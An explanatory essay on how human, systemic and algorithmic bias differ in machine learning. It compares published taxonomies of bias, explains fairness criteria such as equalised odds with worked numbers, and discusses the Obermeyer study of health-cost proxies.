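# Human bias and algorithmic bias in machine learning: how they differ and how each enters training data

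## What does "bias" mean when said of a person, a dataset and an algorithm?

In the everyday sense, bias in machine learning is the unfair treatment of some groups of people by a computer system that learned its rules from examples. Lenders use such systems to choose borrowers, employers to sort applications, hospitals to pick out patients for extra care, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. The unfairness can begin with people, whose prejudices and unequal institutions leave traces in the records the system learns from. It can also arise when the data are gathered, if some groups hardly appear in them, or the model itself can add it through its design, the goal its builders set or the way an organisation uses it. "Human bias" is a systematic slant in people's judgements or institutions, whether or not a computer is involved. "Algorithmic bias", in the narrow sense, is only what the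 model adds beyond its data, although many writers use the phrase for any unfair computer system.

Repairing a system requires knowing which of these went wrong. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with two imaginary co-workers. One, a medical researcher, trains a model on past patients' records to detect heart attacks, but it misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that it had too few examples to learn from, so she adds more records of women who had heart attacks and retrains it, and its performance for women improves. Her colleague, who is hiring lab technicians, trains a model to predict candidates' suitability from their résumés, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. The model marks far fewer women than men as suitable. He also tries adding many more women's résumés, but the results don't change.

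One co-worker's records were accurate, but she had too few of them. The other's records contained wrong answers, and adding résumés didn't help because their ratings came from the same source. If anything, more ratings let a model estimate the raters' slant more precisely. Both co-workers could truthfully complain of "biased data", but neither could have worked out from that phrase what to do next.

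### The senses of the word

Researchers use the word "bias" no more consistently than anyone else. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) ran 6,520 articles through a program that groups texts by the terms they share. They found widely different meanings, with some researchers treating bias as a social harm and others as a number to tune.

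In statistics, an estimator is biased if its average differs from the true value it aims to estimate. The introduction to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan) gives the example of a shop whose delivery estimates are always a few hours too early. The estimates are biased in this sense even though nobody has suffered discrimination.

That last part separates bias from ordinary error. If you measure someone's height many times with a ruler, each reading is the true height plus an error, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019) write as ĥ = h + ε in *Measurement and Fairness*. If the errors centre on zero, they cancel, and the average gets closer to h as you take more readings. Heights reported on dating websites have a different kind of error. Jacobs and Wallach cite research in which both men and women overstated their height, men more often and by more. Collecting more profiles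 would not help, because these errors don't cancel, and they differ by sex. The hiring ratings have the same problem.

In a second technical sense, bias is something every learning system needs. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) explain in *Bias in Machine Learning* that infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples perfectly, and that most of those rules only memorise the examples and fail on new cases. To generalise, a learner has to prefer some rules to others, for instance by assuming that the relation is a straight line. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias" in 1980, and it is now usually called inductive bias. Removing literally all bias from an algorithm would therefore leave it unable to learn. A model with too little inductive bias fits the noise in its examples, while one with too much fits old and new cases equally badly.

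People also need shortcuts, and cognitive bias is the systematic error that comes from them. The classic account is Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which uses the judging of distance as an illustration. People take a sharply outlined object to be near and a blurred one to be far. This mostly works, but it leads them to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on a clear day. The other shortcuts the article describes, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, are likewise "usually effective" and wrong in predictable ways. Cognitive bias need not involve a social group or treat anyone unfairly.

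Prejudice involves a group. According to Hellström and colleagues, bias in the legal sense means judging from preconceived notions instead of looking at the facts impartially. Economists have a narrower concept, "taste-based discrimination", in which an employer values two equally productive workers differently because they belong to different groups.

Statistical discrimination is judging a person by what one expects of their group. Unlike taste-based discrimination, it does not require the employer to dislike anyone. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) presents the models of Phelps (1972) and Arrow (1973), which show how unequal treatment can arise even when employers' preferences have nothing to do with workers' identities. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they rely on the group's average instead. According to *Algorithmic and Economic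 Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), better information about the individual can shrink statistical discrimination, while competition from employers who don't share the distaste reduces taste-based discrimination.

Statistical discrimination can harm applicants who differ from their group's average, even if that average is accurate, as its defenders usually argue. The average may also be accurate because of exclusion. According to *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025), people whom others exclude invest less in their skills, which makes the low expectation of them come true. Giving them the means to invest doesn't solve the problem, because employers still expect little of them. I think this sense of "bias" is the closest to what a predictive model does, although an employer, unlike the model, can ask an applicant a follow-up question.

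Finally, institutions can produce inequality even when no single decision-maker is prejudiced. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) describe police who discriminate by race and so give one group more criminal records. An employer then applies the same rule about criminal records to everyone, and equally qualified applicants fare differently even though the rule doesn't mention race. The 2025 version of the paper reports a field experiment in which racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring.

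A dataset of that employer's decisions could be correct in every row and still contain historical bias, which is past or present inequality that the data record accurately and a model then reproduces. Suresh and Guttag write that this bias arises "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled".

### Which senses carry moral weight

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), one of the earliest papers on the subject, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a computer system biased only if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. Suppose a random glitch in a credit-rating program corrupts the record of an applicant who happens to have an Italian surname, and the program gives that person a worse rating. The result is unfair but not systematic, because another glitch would be no more likely to affect someone with an Italian surname than anyone else. Friedman and Nissenbaum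 call such a program error-prone, not biased. A program that rejects everyone with a long record of unpaid bills is systematic but not unfair, because the lender has a reasonable ground for refusing them. A program that gives worse ratings to a whole ethnic group because of their surnames meets both conditions.

By this test, the early delivery estimates, the straight-line assumption and cognitive bias have no moral significance unless their errors affect one group more than another. Prejudice in hiring easily meets the test. Statistical discrimination is clearly systematic, but people disagree about whether it is unfair. American law permits some forms of it if the decision-maker can prove that decisions made without the group information would be statistically worse.

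The term "bias" is hardest to apply to data that accurately record an unjust world. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) separates statistical bias in data (a mismatch between the sample and the world as it is) from societal bias (objectionable social arrangements that the data faithfully show). The paper argues that even if we could measure crime perfectly, the data would be free from bias statistically but not normatively, because crime rates reflect social bias, including in how a society defines crime.

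The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose book on bias Public Discourse (2023) reviewed, takes bias to involve "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". This definition can explain that double answer, because the perfect crime data meet a norm of accuracy but not a norm of justice. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) makes the same distinction between the world as it is and the world as it ought to be, and finds that machine learning researchers generally measure against the second.

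Kelly also holds that the word has a pejorative and a non-pejorative sense, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, disputes that this distinction achieves what Kelly intends. Defining bias as any deviation from a standard may also be too broad, since every crime would then be a bias, and so would an athlete's failure at a tryout. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) makes this objection to a different definition, and Kelly's word "systematic" already excludes some of these cases. The paper proposes that bias violates a symmetry that the context calls for, such as equal treatment of equally qualified applicants. On either account, someone has to decide which standard applies, because a dataset cannot determine it.

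### How a model comes to make a decision

Suresh and Guttag use a hypothetical loan-approval system to show how a model is built. Its builders first choose a target population, such as everyone in one state who has applied for a loan. They can't collect data on everyone, so they take a sample. For each person in it, they record features, such as income, debts and occupation, and a label, which is the answer the model must learn to predict. Here the label could be whether the person paid back an earlier loan.

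With 1,000 people in the dataset, the team might train on 600, use 100 to compare versions of the model, and keep 300 out of sight for a final test. Training is a search for the rule whose outputs come closest to the labels. A common measure of closeness adds up the squared misses,

L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where xᵢ stands for the features of person i, f(xᵢ) for the model's output and yᵢ for the label. The formula contains the recorded label and nothing else about the truth. If yᵢ is wrong, training pulls the model towards the wrong answer just as hard.

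The model usually gives a new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and someone sets a threshold above which applicants are approved. If the score is a sound probability of repayment and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors. A lender who fears bad loans more than lost customers will set it higher. The system is then put into use, and the people it scores may be quite different from those in the sample.

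The label deserves more suspicion than it tends to get. It is usually meant to measure a construct, something nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness or the need for medical care, so the builders have to pick a measurable proxy. Jacobs and Wallach discuss health programmes that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the need for care. Two equally ill patients can run up very different bills if one of them has trouble getting to see a doctor. Arrests are a similarly poor proxy for crimes, because police make false arrests and many crimes lead to no arrest.

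Barocas and colleagues add that a bias in the definition of the label is "guaranteed to bias the predictions" relative to the construct, whereas a bias in a feature need not be. Training can give a misleading feature little weight, but it fits the predictions to the label. Some labels measure their construct much better than others. Court records show whether a defendant appeared, but no such record shows whether someone is a "good employee", and a builder who uses performance reviews instead inherits any bias the managers had.

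### Counting unequal treatment

Suppose the colleague with the hiring model tests it on 200 résumés that weren't in its training data, half from men and half from women. Human raters have labeled each one suitable or unsuitable. The numbers are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 100 | 100 |
| Rated suitable | 60 | 30 |
| Rated suitable and shortlisted by the model | 48 | 24 |
| Rated unsuitable | 40 | 70 |
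| Rated unsuitable but shortlisted by the model | 8 | 14 |
| Selection rate | 56/100 = 56% | 38/100 = 38% |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 8/40 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the positive decision, here a place on the shortlist. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label who get the positive decision, and the false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label who get it. A positive decision can be bad for the person who receives it. In a model that predicts reoffending, it marks someone as dangerous, so a false positive is the error that harms the defendant. The heart-attack detector had a low true positive rate for women, which means it had a high false negative rate for them.

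By selection rate the hiring model favours men by 18 points. By the other two measures it treats the groups identically, which means that it satisfies equalised odds, a criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equalised odds requires the decision to be independent of the group once we know the label. For a yes-or-no decision Ŷ, a label Y and two groups A = 0 and A = 1, that is

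P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The case y = 1 equalises true positive rates, and the case y = 0 equalises false positive rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

Hardt and colleagues object to requiring equal selection rates because a firm could comply by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They also point out that if the outcome really is more common in one group, the requirement would rule out even a perfect predictor. Equalised odds always allows a perfect predictor, because a model whose every decision matches the label has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups.

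That argument is only as reliable as the labels. The selection rate depends only on the decisions and the groups, but both error rates also depend on the recorded labels. Suppose the raters judged men accurately but underrated women, and 20 of the 70 women they marked unsuitable were in fact suitable. Suppose also that the model shortlisted 4 of those 20, the same one in five as among all 70. Then 50 women were suitable and the model shortlisted 24 + 4 = 28 of them, a true positive rate of 56%, against 80% for men. The test, which used the recorded labels, showed no gap. A model that copied the raters exactly would get a perfect score on that test for both sexes while rejecting all 20 of the women they had misjudged.

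In their chapter *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues concede that satisfying the criterion with respect to an inadequate label "does no good". They add that the objection applies just as much to training on such labels, and that where people cannot agree on an adequate label it may be right to stop using the method. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their test, which uses only decisions, groups and recorded outcomes. They prove that situations with quite different causes can produce identical figures on all three. The builder of the heart-attack detector, whose labels were right, can notice the problem because the detector fails equalised odds, but the hiring model can pass.

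## How do researchers separate human bias from algorithmic bias?

It seems natural to classify the hiring model's fault as human bias, since people had underrated the women. The heart-attack detector's fault is harder to classify because a person chose its records, but the harm came from how little the program could learn from them.

Researchers' taxonomies of bias use different criteria. Some researchers classify bias by when it began, others by the step at which it entered, and others by whether it lies in an institution, a person's thinking or a calculation. The same case can therefore count as human bias in one taxonomy and as a data problem in another.

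### Dividing by origin

Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper gives the oldest list of bias types still in wide use. They studied 17 computer systems from fields including banking and medicine, and sorted the biases they found by origin. Preexisting bias exists before the system, in society or in its designers, who may not be aware of it. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the design, for example when a screen has no room for all the options or a formula captures a vague concept badly. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, because knowledge has changed or because the users aren't the people the designers had in mind. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives an example of emergent bias in which people who cannot read are given written instructions.

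Their first example is airline reservation systems. In the 1980s, American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo dominated the American market. When a travel agent entered a trip, the system ranked the possible flights and favoured journeys that stayed on one airline. For a traveller flying American from Phoenix to New York and then on to London, it ranked American's London flight above an equally good British one, although the traveller had to change planes either way. This systematically disadvantaged foreign airlines with few flights inside the United States and domestic airlines that didn't fly abroad. Agents mostly booked from the first screen, so airlines with low-ranked flights lost sales.

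The flight data in this case could be entirely correct, because the slant came from the ranking rule. That looks like technical bias, since the rule used "same airline" as a crude measure of convenience. But the owners of the two systems also profited from the rule, and if they chose it for that reason, the bias was preexisting. Nobody could tell which it was from the code alone, because the difference lies in the owners' motives. Any attempt to classify bias by origin has this difficulty, since it requires knowing the system's history as well as how it works.

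### Dividing by stage

Suresh and Guttag sort harms by the step at which they enter, which an investigator can often establish without knowing anybody's motives. They describe the making of a model as a chain of functions. Let X be the features one would really like to know about people, and Y the outcome one would really like to predict. In the hiring case, X would be the applicants' actual skills and Y how well they would do the job. The builders have to make do with less:

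- The sampling function s takes the N people in the target population and picks out the n people in the dataset: X_N → X_n.
- The measurement functions r and t turn the constructs into recorded proxies, r: X → X′ and t: Y → Y′. Skills become lines on a résumé, and job performance becomes somebody's rating.
- The learned function f goes from the recorded features to the recorded labels, X′ → Y′. The ideal function would go from X to Y.
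- The evaluation function k computes a measure of quality, E, from the model's results on test data, which the builders may have gathered by a different process.
- The deployment function h produces the actual decision, d = h(f(x), z), from the model's output for a new person x and whatever else the decision-maker knows, z.

Six of the seven sources of harm that Suresh and Guttag name fit into this chain. The exception is historical bias, which exists in X and Y themselves before anyone samples or measures anything.

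Representation bias comes from sampling or from the choice of target population. Data from Boston may not represent people in Indianapolis. Even a perfect random sample can have this problem. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, the model has much less data about them than about everyone else.

Measurement bias occurs in r and t. If a company inspects one of its factories more often than the others, it will record more errors there even if the workers are just as careful. Suresh and Guttag also count the cognitive biases of annotators (the people who label examples) as measurement bias, because they distort how labels are recorded.

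Aggregation bias and learning bias both arise in the learned function f. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one rule to groups that need different ones, which assumes that the relation between features and labels, p(Y′ | X′), is the same for everyone. Suresh and Guttag cite research on the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago, where a general language tool could mistake a local rapper's lyrics for aggression. Learning bias comes from how training optimises f. For instance, compressing a model to save memory can preserve what it has learned about common cases but lose what it has learned about rare ones.

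Evaluation bias arises in k or in the test data. Photographs of dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of one common set of test faces and 4.4% of another. A program that got all of those photographs wrong and all the others right would still have scored 92.6% on the first set and 95.6% on the second. Deployment bias arises in h, as when courts use a tool for estimating the risk of reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence.

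Researchers locate the source of a bias to rule out fixes that cannot affect it. Collecting more data changes only s. The new examples still pass through the same r and t, so any measurement bias remains, as the man with the hiring model discovered. Changing the labels or the training objective may do little for a group that hardly appears in the data.

The best place to correct a bias isn't always where it arises, though. Historical bias arises outside every function, but Suresh and Guttag suggest that builders may be able to counter it through the sampling function, s, by deliberately over- or under-sampling. An employer with few women among its past engineers could deliberately train on an unrepresentative sample, with a larger share of successful women than its own history contains.

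The notation describes the process without proving anything about it, and the description is incomplete. None of the functions represents the decision to build the system or the effect of the decision d on the world, although Suresh and Guttag point out that decisions change the world from which the next data will come. They also chose not to provide a table of remedies, because they don't want to suggest that a general set of solutions exists.

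### Institutions, minds and mathematics

Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) distinguish systemic, human, and statistical or computational bias in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for NIST, the US government's standards agency.

One classification separates systemic bias, human bias, and statistical and computational bias. Systemic bias results from institutional procedures that favour some groups, whether or not anyone is prejudiced. Human bias is systematic error in the thinking of individuals or groups, from a design team's assumptions to the way a user reads the output. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from the mathematics, such as a model that fits its examples too closely or a cleaning procedure that mishandles unusual cases. "Human bias" is narrower here than in the broad sense,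 which also covers systemic bias because it includes institutions.

Schwartz and colleagues object that most attempts to reduce bias address only its computational part. They do not expect awareness to solve the rest, because people's biases are mostly implicit and knowing about them does not bring them under control.

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, has separate headings for human cognitive biases, data bias, and bias introduced by engineering decisions. It puts societal bias under human cognitive biases, so it classifies the bias of an unjust institution as cognitive, whereas Schwartz and colleagues classify it as systemic.

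ISO/IEC also lists the design of rule-based systems under human cognitive biases but the selection of an algorithm under engineering decisions, although engineers make both choices. The split is defensible because someone who writes a rule by hand puts a belief directly into the system, whereas the choice of a learning algorithm takes effect only through the data. Still, the split separates two kinds of engineering work rather than people from machines.

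Neither text seems to have a successor. NIST published Schwartz and colleagues' text in March 2022 and still offered it on its website in May 2026. A British catalogue marks ISO/IEC's 2021 edition as current. Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026) has the same number and title, but is probably a national adoption of the international text, not a new edition. Both divisions therefore predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

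### Biases that need no correction

The lists so far mostly cover biases that need fixing. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, add that some biases are harmless and others are worth creating. Like Kelly, they measure bias against a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. A system may have to depart from one standard to meet another.

In statistics, the average squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance (how much it varies from one sample to the next). An unbiased method with a variance of 9 has an average squared error of 9. A method with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an error of 1² + 4 = 5, so a builder with little data should prefer the biased one. Many learning programs have settings designed to reduce variance by adding some bias.

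In other examples, the bias serves a moral purpose. Danks and London imagine a healthcare allocation system trained on data that show the population as it ought to be, so that its decisions don't preserve existing injustice. The training data are biased by the statistical standard. Danks and London also mention an autonomous weapon with a module that forbids it to fire near a UNESCO-protected historical site. The module biases the weapon's decisions away from its military task, but nobody would want to remove it for that reason.

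If builders know how their measurements are skewed but can't avoid it, they can also bias the algorithm in the opposite direction to compensate. The correction is only as accurate as their knowledge of the skew. Sometimes they can't meet both legal and statistical standards. If a legally protected characteristic such as sex carries real information about the outcome, ignoring it makes the predictions statistically worse, but using it breaks a legal norm.

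Danks and London distinguish five kinds of bias. Training data bias comes from the data used to train the system, and algorithmic processing bias comes from the algorithm itself. Algorithmic focus bias comes from using information that shouldn't be used or leaving out information that would help. Transfer context bias comes from using a system outside the setting its builders intended, and interpretation bias comes from misreading the system's output.

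In their example of a self-driving car, the type of bias depends on what the builders intended, even though the car, the data and the accidents are the same. A car that has learned to drive on American roads will do badly in Britain, where people drive on the left. If its builders intended it only for the United States, this is transfer context bias, and whoever shipped it to Britain is at fault. If they intended it for the whole world, it is training data bias.

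### The taxonomies side by side

The table matches biases across the lists by where they occur in Suresh and Guttag's chain. Suresh and Guttag suggest that preexisting bias might correspond to historical bias. The other matches follow from the definitions and are less exact.

| Where the bias sits | Suresh and Guttag | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Schwartz and colleagues | ISO/IEC | Danks and London |
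|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world itself (X and Y) | Historical | Preexisting | Systemic | Human cognitive (societal bias) | Training data |
| Target population, or s | Representation | Preexisting or emergent | Statistical | Data (sampling) | Training data or transfer context |
| r and t | Measurement | Preexisting or technical | Human or statistical | Data (labels and labelling) | Training data or algorithmic focus |
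| f: one rule for everyone | Aggregation | Technical | Statistical | Data (aggregation) | Processing |
| f: how training optimises it | Learning | Technical | Statistical | Engineering decisions | Processing |
| k, or the test data | Evaluation | No clear match | Statistical | No separate heading | No clear match |
| h | Deployment | Emergent | Human | Human cognitive (automation bias) | Transfer context or interpretation |

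The lists agree most about learning bias, which they all classify as technical, and about an unjust world, which none of them attributes to the algorithm. They agree least about samples and labels. For example, a manager's prejudiced rating starts as a human judgement and becomes a data problem when an engineer downloads it to train a model. Much of the confusion about "human" and "algorithmic" bias comes from these two categories, where people produce the error and a model then learns from it.

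### How AI researchers use the word

The survey by Jarrahi and colleagues shows that AI research is far from sharing any of these vocabularies. They searched for "bias" in titles, abstracts and keywords and found 16,464 papers. Removing duplicates, older papers and those not in English left 14,355, and a filter for AI terms such as "deep learning" reduced that to 6,520.

They then ran the abstracts through latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. They used a statistical criterion to set the number of topics at 39, ran the program three times, and kept the 24 topics that came up every time. Two of the authors looked at the leading words and papers for each topic and removed six that they judged incoherent or irrelevant. The two agreed 75% of the time on whether a topic had to do with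 bias.

The 18 topics that remained fall into four themes: algorithmic bias, data bias, bias in particular applications, and social and ethical bias. Jarrahi and colleagues find two conceptions of bias in these themes. In the technical conception, bias is a persistent departure from accuracy, which researchers can measure and reduce. In the sociotechnical conception, it is an unfair difference in outcomes between social groups, and it arises from a system together with the institutions around it. Some researchers add bias on purpose. For example, people tend to look at the middle of a picture, so researchers build that tendency into programs that predict where people will look.

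Some of this variety comes from unrelated technical meanings of "bias" rather than from disagreement about bias in areas such as hiring. In a neural network, a "bias" is a number that the network adds to a neuron's input, and in magnetic resonance imaging, a "bias field" is a smooth distortion of the image. A search for the word returns papers on both. Jarrahi and colleagues concede that their topics don't centre entirely on bias.

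The way the survey sorts papers about the same problem is a more serious sign of confusion. It puts research on datasets with too few examples of some class under "algorithmic bias", but Suresh and Guttag would call this representation bias and trace it to the sample. The survey also credits Suresh and Guttag with six categories, although their 2021 paper has seven. It omits learning bias, the closest of the seven to algorithmic bias in the narrow sense.

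### A case that fits every category

Street Bump is a smartphone app that detects bumps during car journeys and reports their location, so that a city can decide which roads to repair. It was supposed to make repairs fairer, but people in richer neighbourhoods are more likely to own smartphones, so the app reports more bumps there. Stinson, who takes the case from the researcher Kate Crawford, writes that "it is hard to say" which of Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories this bias belongs to. It counts as preexisting because phone ownership was unequal before the app existed, as technical because the app depends on a technology found only in some phones, and as emergent because the actual users differed from those the designers had expected.

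Dividing by stage helps only partly because, as Suresh and Guttag accept, their categories overlap. If each record is a bump, the dataset lacks bumps from poor neighbourhoods, and the fault is in s. If each record is a road with a number of reported bumps, every road is in the dataset but the count is too low where few drivers have phones, so the fault is in t, as with the factory that gets more inspections. The overlap does little harm here because the repair is the same under either description. Putting the app on buses or refuse trucks that cover the whole city would help, but collecting more reports from the same drivers would not.

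Stinson proposes separating two questions. The first is where in the system the bias occurs, which could be in the choice of problem, the data, the algorithm's design, the building of the model or its use. The second is who, if anyone, is responsible. A skewed dataset doesn't prove that the people who gathered it behaved badly, and a model can be unfair despite good intentions. To distinguish degrees of blame, Stinson borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk and negligent if they don't know of the risk but should.

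In 2020, Toronto school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The list of names was accurate and there is no sign that anyone meant to disadvantage these children, so the bias came from the sorting rule. Stinson treats the question of whether the boards should have foreseen this as a grey area.

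In other cases, it is clear where the bias enters, but many people share the blame. Stinson attributes the shortage of Black women in face datasets, a fault in the data, partly to who gets to work in computer science, which no one researcher determines. By contrast, she calls two researchers negligent for training a program to detect "criminality" from photographs of faces. That project went wrong from the choice of problem, and the researchers could have learned why from plenty of published work.

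### Is every algorithmic bias human in the end?

One objection to separating human bias from algorithmic bias is that the second is just an indirect form of the first. People choose the data, the objective and the threshold, and Schwartz and colleagues note that design teams bring their cognitive biases to all of these choices. Giving algorithmic bias a separate name could also help the people responsible avoid blame. For example, when Stanford's hospital left junior doctors who were treating COVID-19 patients out of its first round of vaccinations, those in charge blamed "the algorithm", according to Stinson.

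The objection is right about responsibility. Stinson makes a similar point about the common practice of training a model for the highest average accuracy. This practice can favour the majority, and researchers are responsible for choosing it even though a computer does the calculations.

An engineer can choose to maximise average accuracy without being biased for or against any group, so a human choice doesn't always reflect a human bias. If everyone involved were replaced by people with no prejudices, the hiring ratings would change, because the original raters were biased. The effect of maximising average accuracy would stay the same if the new engineers chose the same objective, which they might well do because it looks neutral. Training staff to recognise their prejudices could therefore improve the ratings without changing the objective. It wouldn't remove historical bias either, because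 unprejudiced staff would inherit the same records.

Researchers can sometimes change one part of the system and hold the others fixed. If the gap between groups shrinks when they retrain on the same data with a different objective, the old objective contributed to the gap. If it shrinks when they correct the labels and keep the same training method, the original labels contributed to it. These tests are more useful than asking whether a person was involved, because people are involved in every system.

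Researchers can't always divide a gap into a human share and an algorithmic share, because the two sources can multiply each other. Suresh and Guttag note that learning bias can make things worse for groups that are already rare in the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diagnostic model misses more cases in one group than in another, and that the gap is 12 percentage points with unbalanced data and a compact model. Balancing the data alone cuts the gap to 2 points, and using a full-sized model alone cuts it to 3. The data then appear to account for 10 points and the compact model for 9, which adds up to 19, more than the whole gap. The builders can't say which was to blame, but they know that either repair would remove most of the gap, so they can pick the cheaper one.

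## What does a model learn from biased labels?

A model trained on biased labels learns to predict those labels, including their bias. How much harm this causes depends on how the labels are biased and how people use the model's scores to make decisions.

A rater can be prejudiced or just mistaken, like the people who underrated the women's résumés. Annotators can also misread the language of a group they don't belong to, without any ill will towards it. Designers can choose a proxy that differs from the construct, in which case every record may be accurate and still fail to measure the construct. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise separates "proxy failure" from "label-generation failure". The two need different repairs, because better raters would have helped the women, but recording hospital bills more carefully won't make them a measure of illness.

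### Two groups of applicants

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified. Raters pass 90% of the qualified people in A but only 60% of those in B, and they pass nobody who is unqualified. The labels then mark 450 people in A and 300 in B as suitable, although the groups are equally qualified.

Suppose also that the features reveal who is qualified and who belongs to which group, but nothing else of use. All the qualified people in B look the same to the model, so it has to give them a single score, q. If a share p of them have a positive label, the average squared miss is

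p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p. The model therefore gives qualified people in A a score of 0.9, qualified people in B a score of 0.6, and everyone else 0.

If an employer fills 500 places by rank, all of them go to group A, because its members score 0.9 and group B's score 0.6. The raters were less extreme. Drawing 500 names at random from the people they passed would give about 300 places to A and 200 to B. With real data the two groups' scores would overlap, so ranking would rarely exclude B completely.

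The result changes if the features don't indicate a person's group, even indirectly. The model then can't separate the 1,000 qualified people by group, and because 750 of them have positive labels, it scores them all at 0.75. A lottery among them would give each group about 250 places.

The outcome also changes if the employer accepts everyone who scores above 0.5. All 1,000 qualified people then get in, including the 250 whom the raters turned down, so the model's decisions are fairer than the labels it learned from. This happens only because the raters passed more than half of the qualified people in group B. If they had passed only 40%, the model would have scored those 500 people at 0.4 and rejected them all, including the 200 whom the raters had passed.

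Testing the model against the raters' labels would be misleading even when the model makes no mistakes. With the cut-off at 0.5, it accepts 50 people in A and 200 in B whom the raters labelled unsuitable. The measured false positive rate is therefore 50/550, or 9%, for A and 200/700, or 29%, for B. A model that decides every case correctly fails equalised odds and appears to favour B. A team that trusted the test might close the gap by rejecting qualified people from B.

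As with the women's résumés, more data from the same raters would only make the model reproduce their bias more precisely. With 500 qualified people in B, its estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 0.022. With 50,000, the standard error would be about 0.002. The ranking is unfair because the raters overlooked qualified people at different rates in the two groups. If they had overlooked a quarter of the qualified people in each group, both groups would score 0.75 and the ranking would be fair.

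Real hiring data can contain biased labels. *Competing Risks* (2025) cites research in which models trained on past hiring decisions underestimated women's qualifications. An employer's records may also lack outcomes for the people it never hired.

### Health care costs as a proxy for need

The best-known case of a bad proxy comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

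In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of an academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

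Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score, so they had to be more ill to get the same priority. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

Some common checks would have missed this. The score was well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A comparison of selection rates would have suggested a bias in favor of Black patients, who made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile but only 11.9% of the sample. They were over-represented because they were in worse health, with an average of 1.9 active conditions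 against 1.2 for White patients. Given that difference, their share above the 97th percentile should have been even higher.

The disparity arises because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap. Poorer patients may find it harder to travel to an appointment or take time off work. Many Black patients trust the health system less, and doctors may treat them differently. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Whatever the mix of causes, they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health", so making the software better at predicting costs would not have fixed the disparity.

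To measure the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the disparity but doesn't predict what a better label would achieve, because the simulation used the patients' actual later health, which no model has when it makes predictions.

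### What changing the label did

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. They trained on two thirds of the data, tested on the rest, and left out race as before. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label used in training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
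|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The patients selected with the new label accounted for more of the illness but less of the hospital's spending, which is a loss if the programme exists to save money. Since only the label changed, the experiment shows fairly directly that the label was responsible for the difference.

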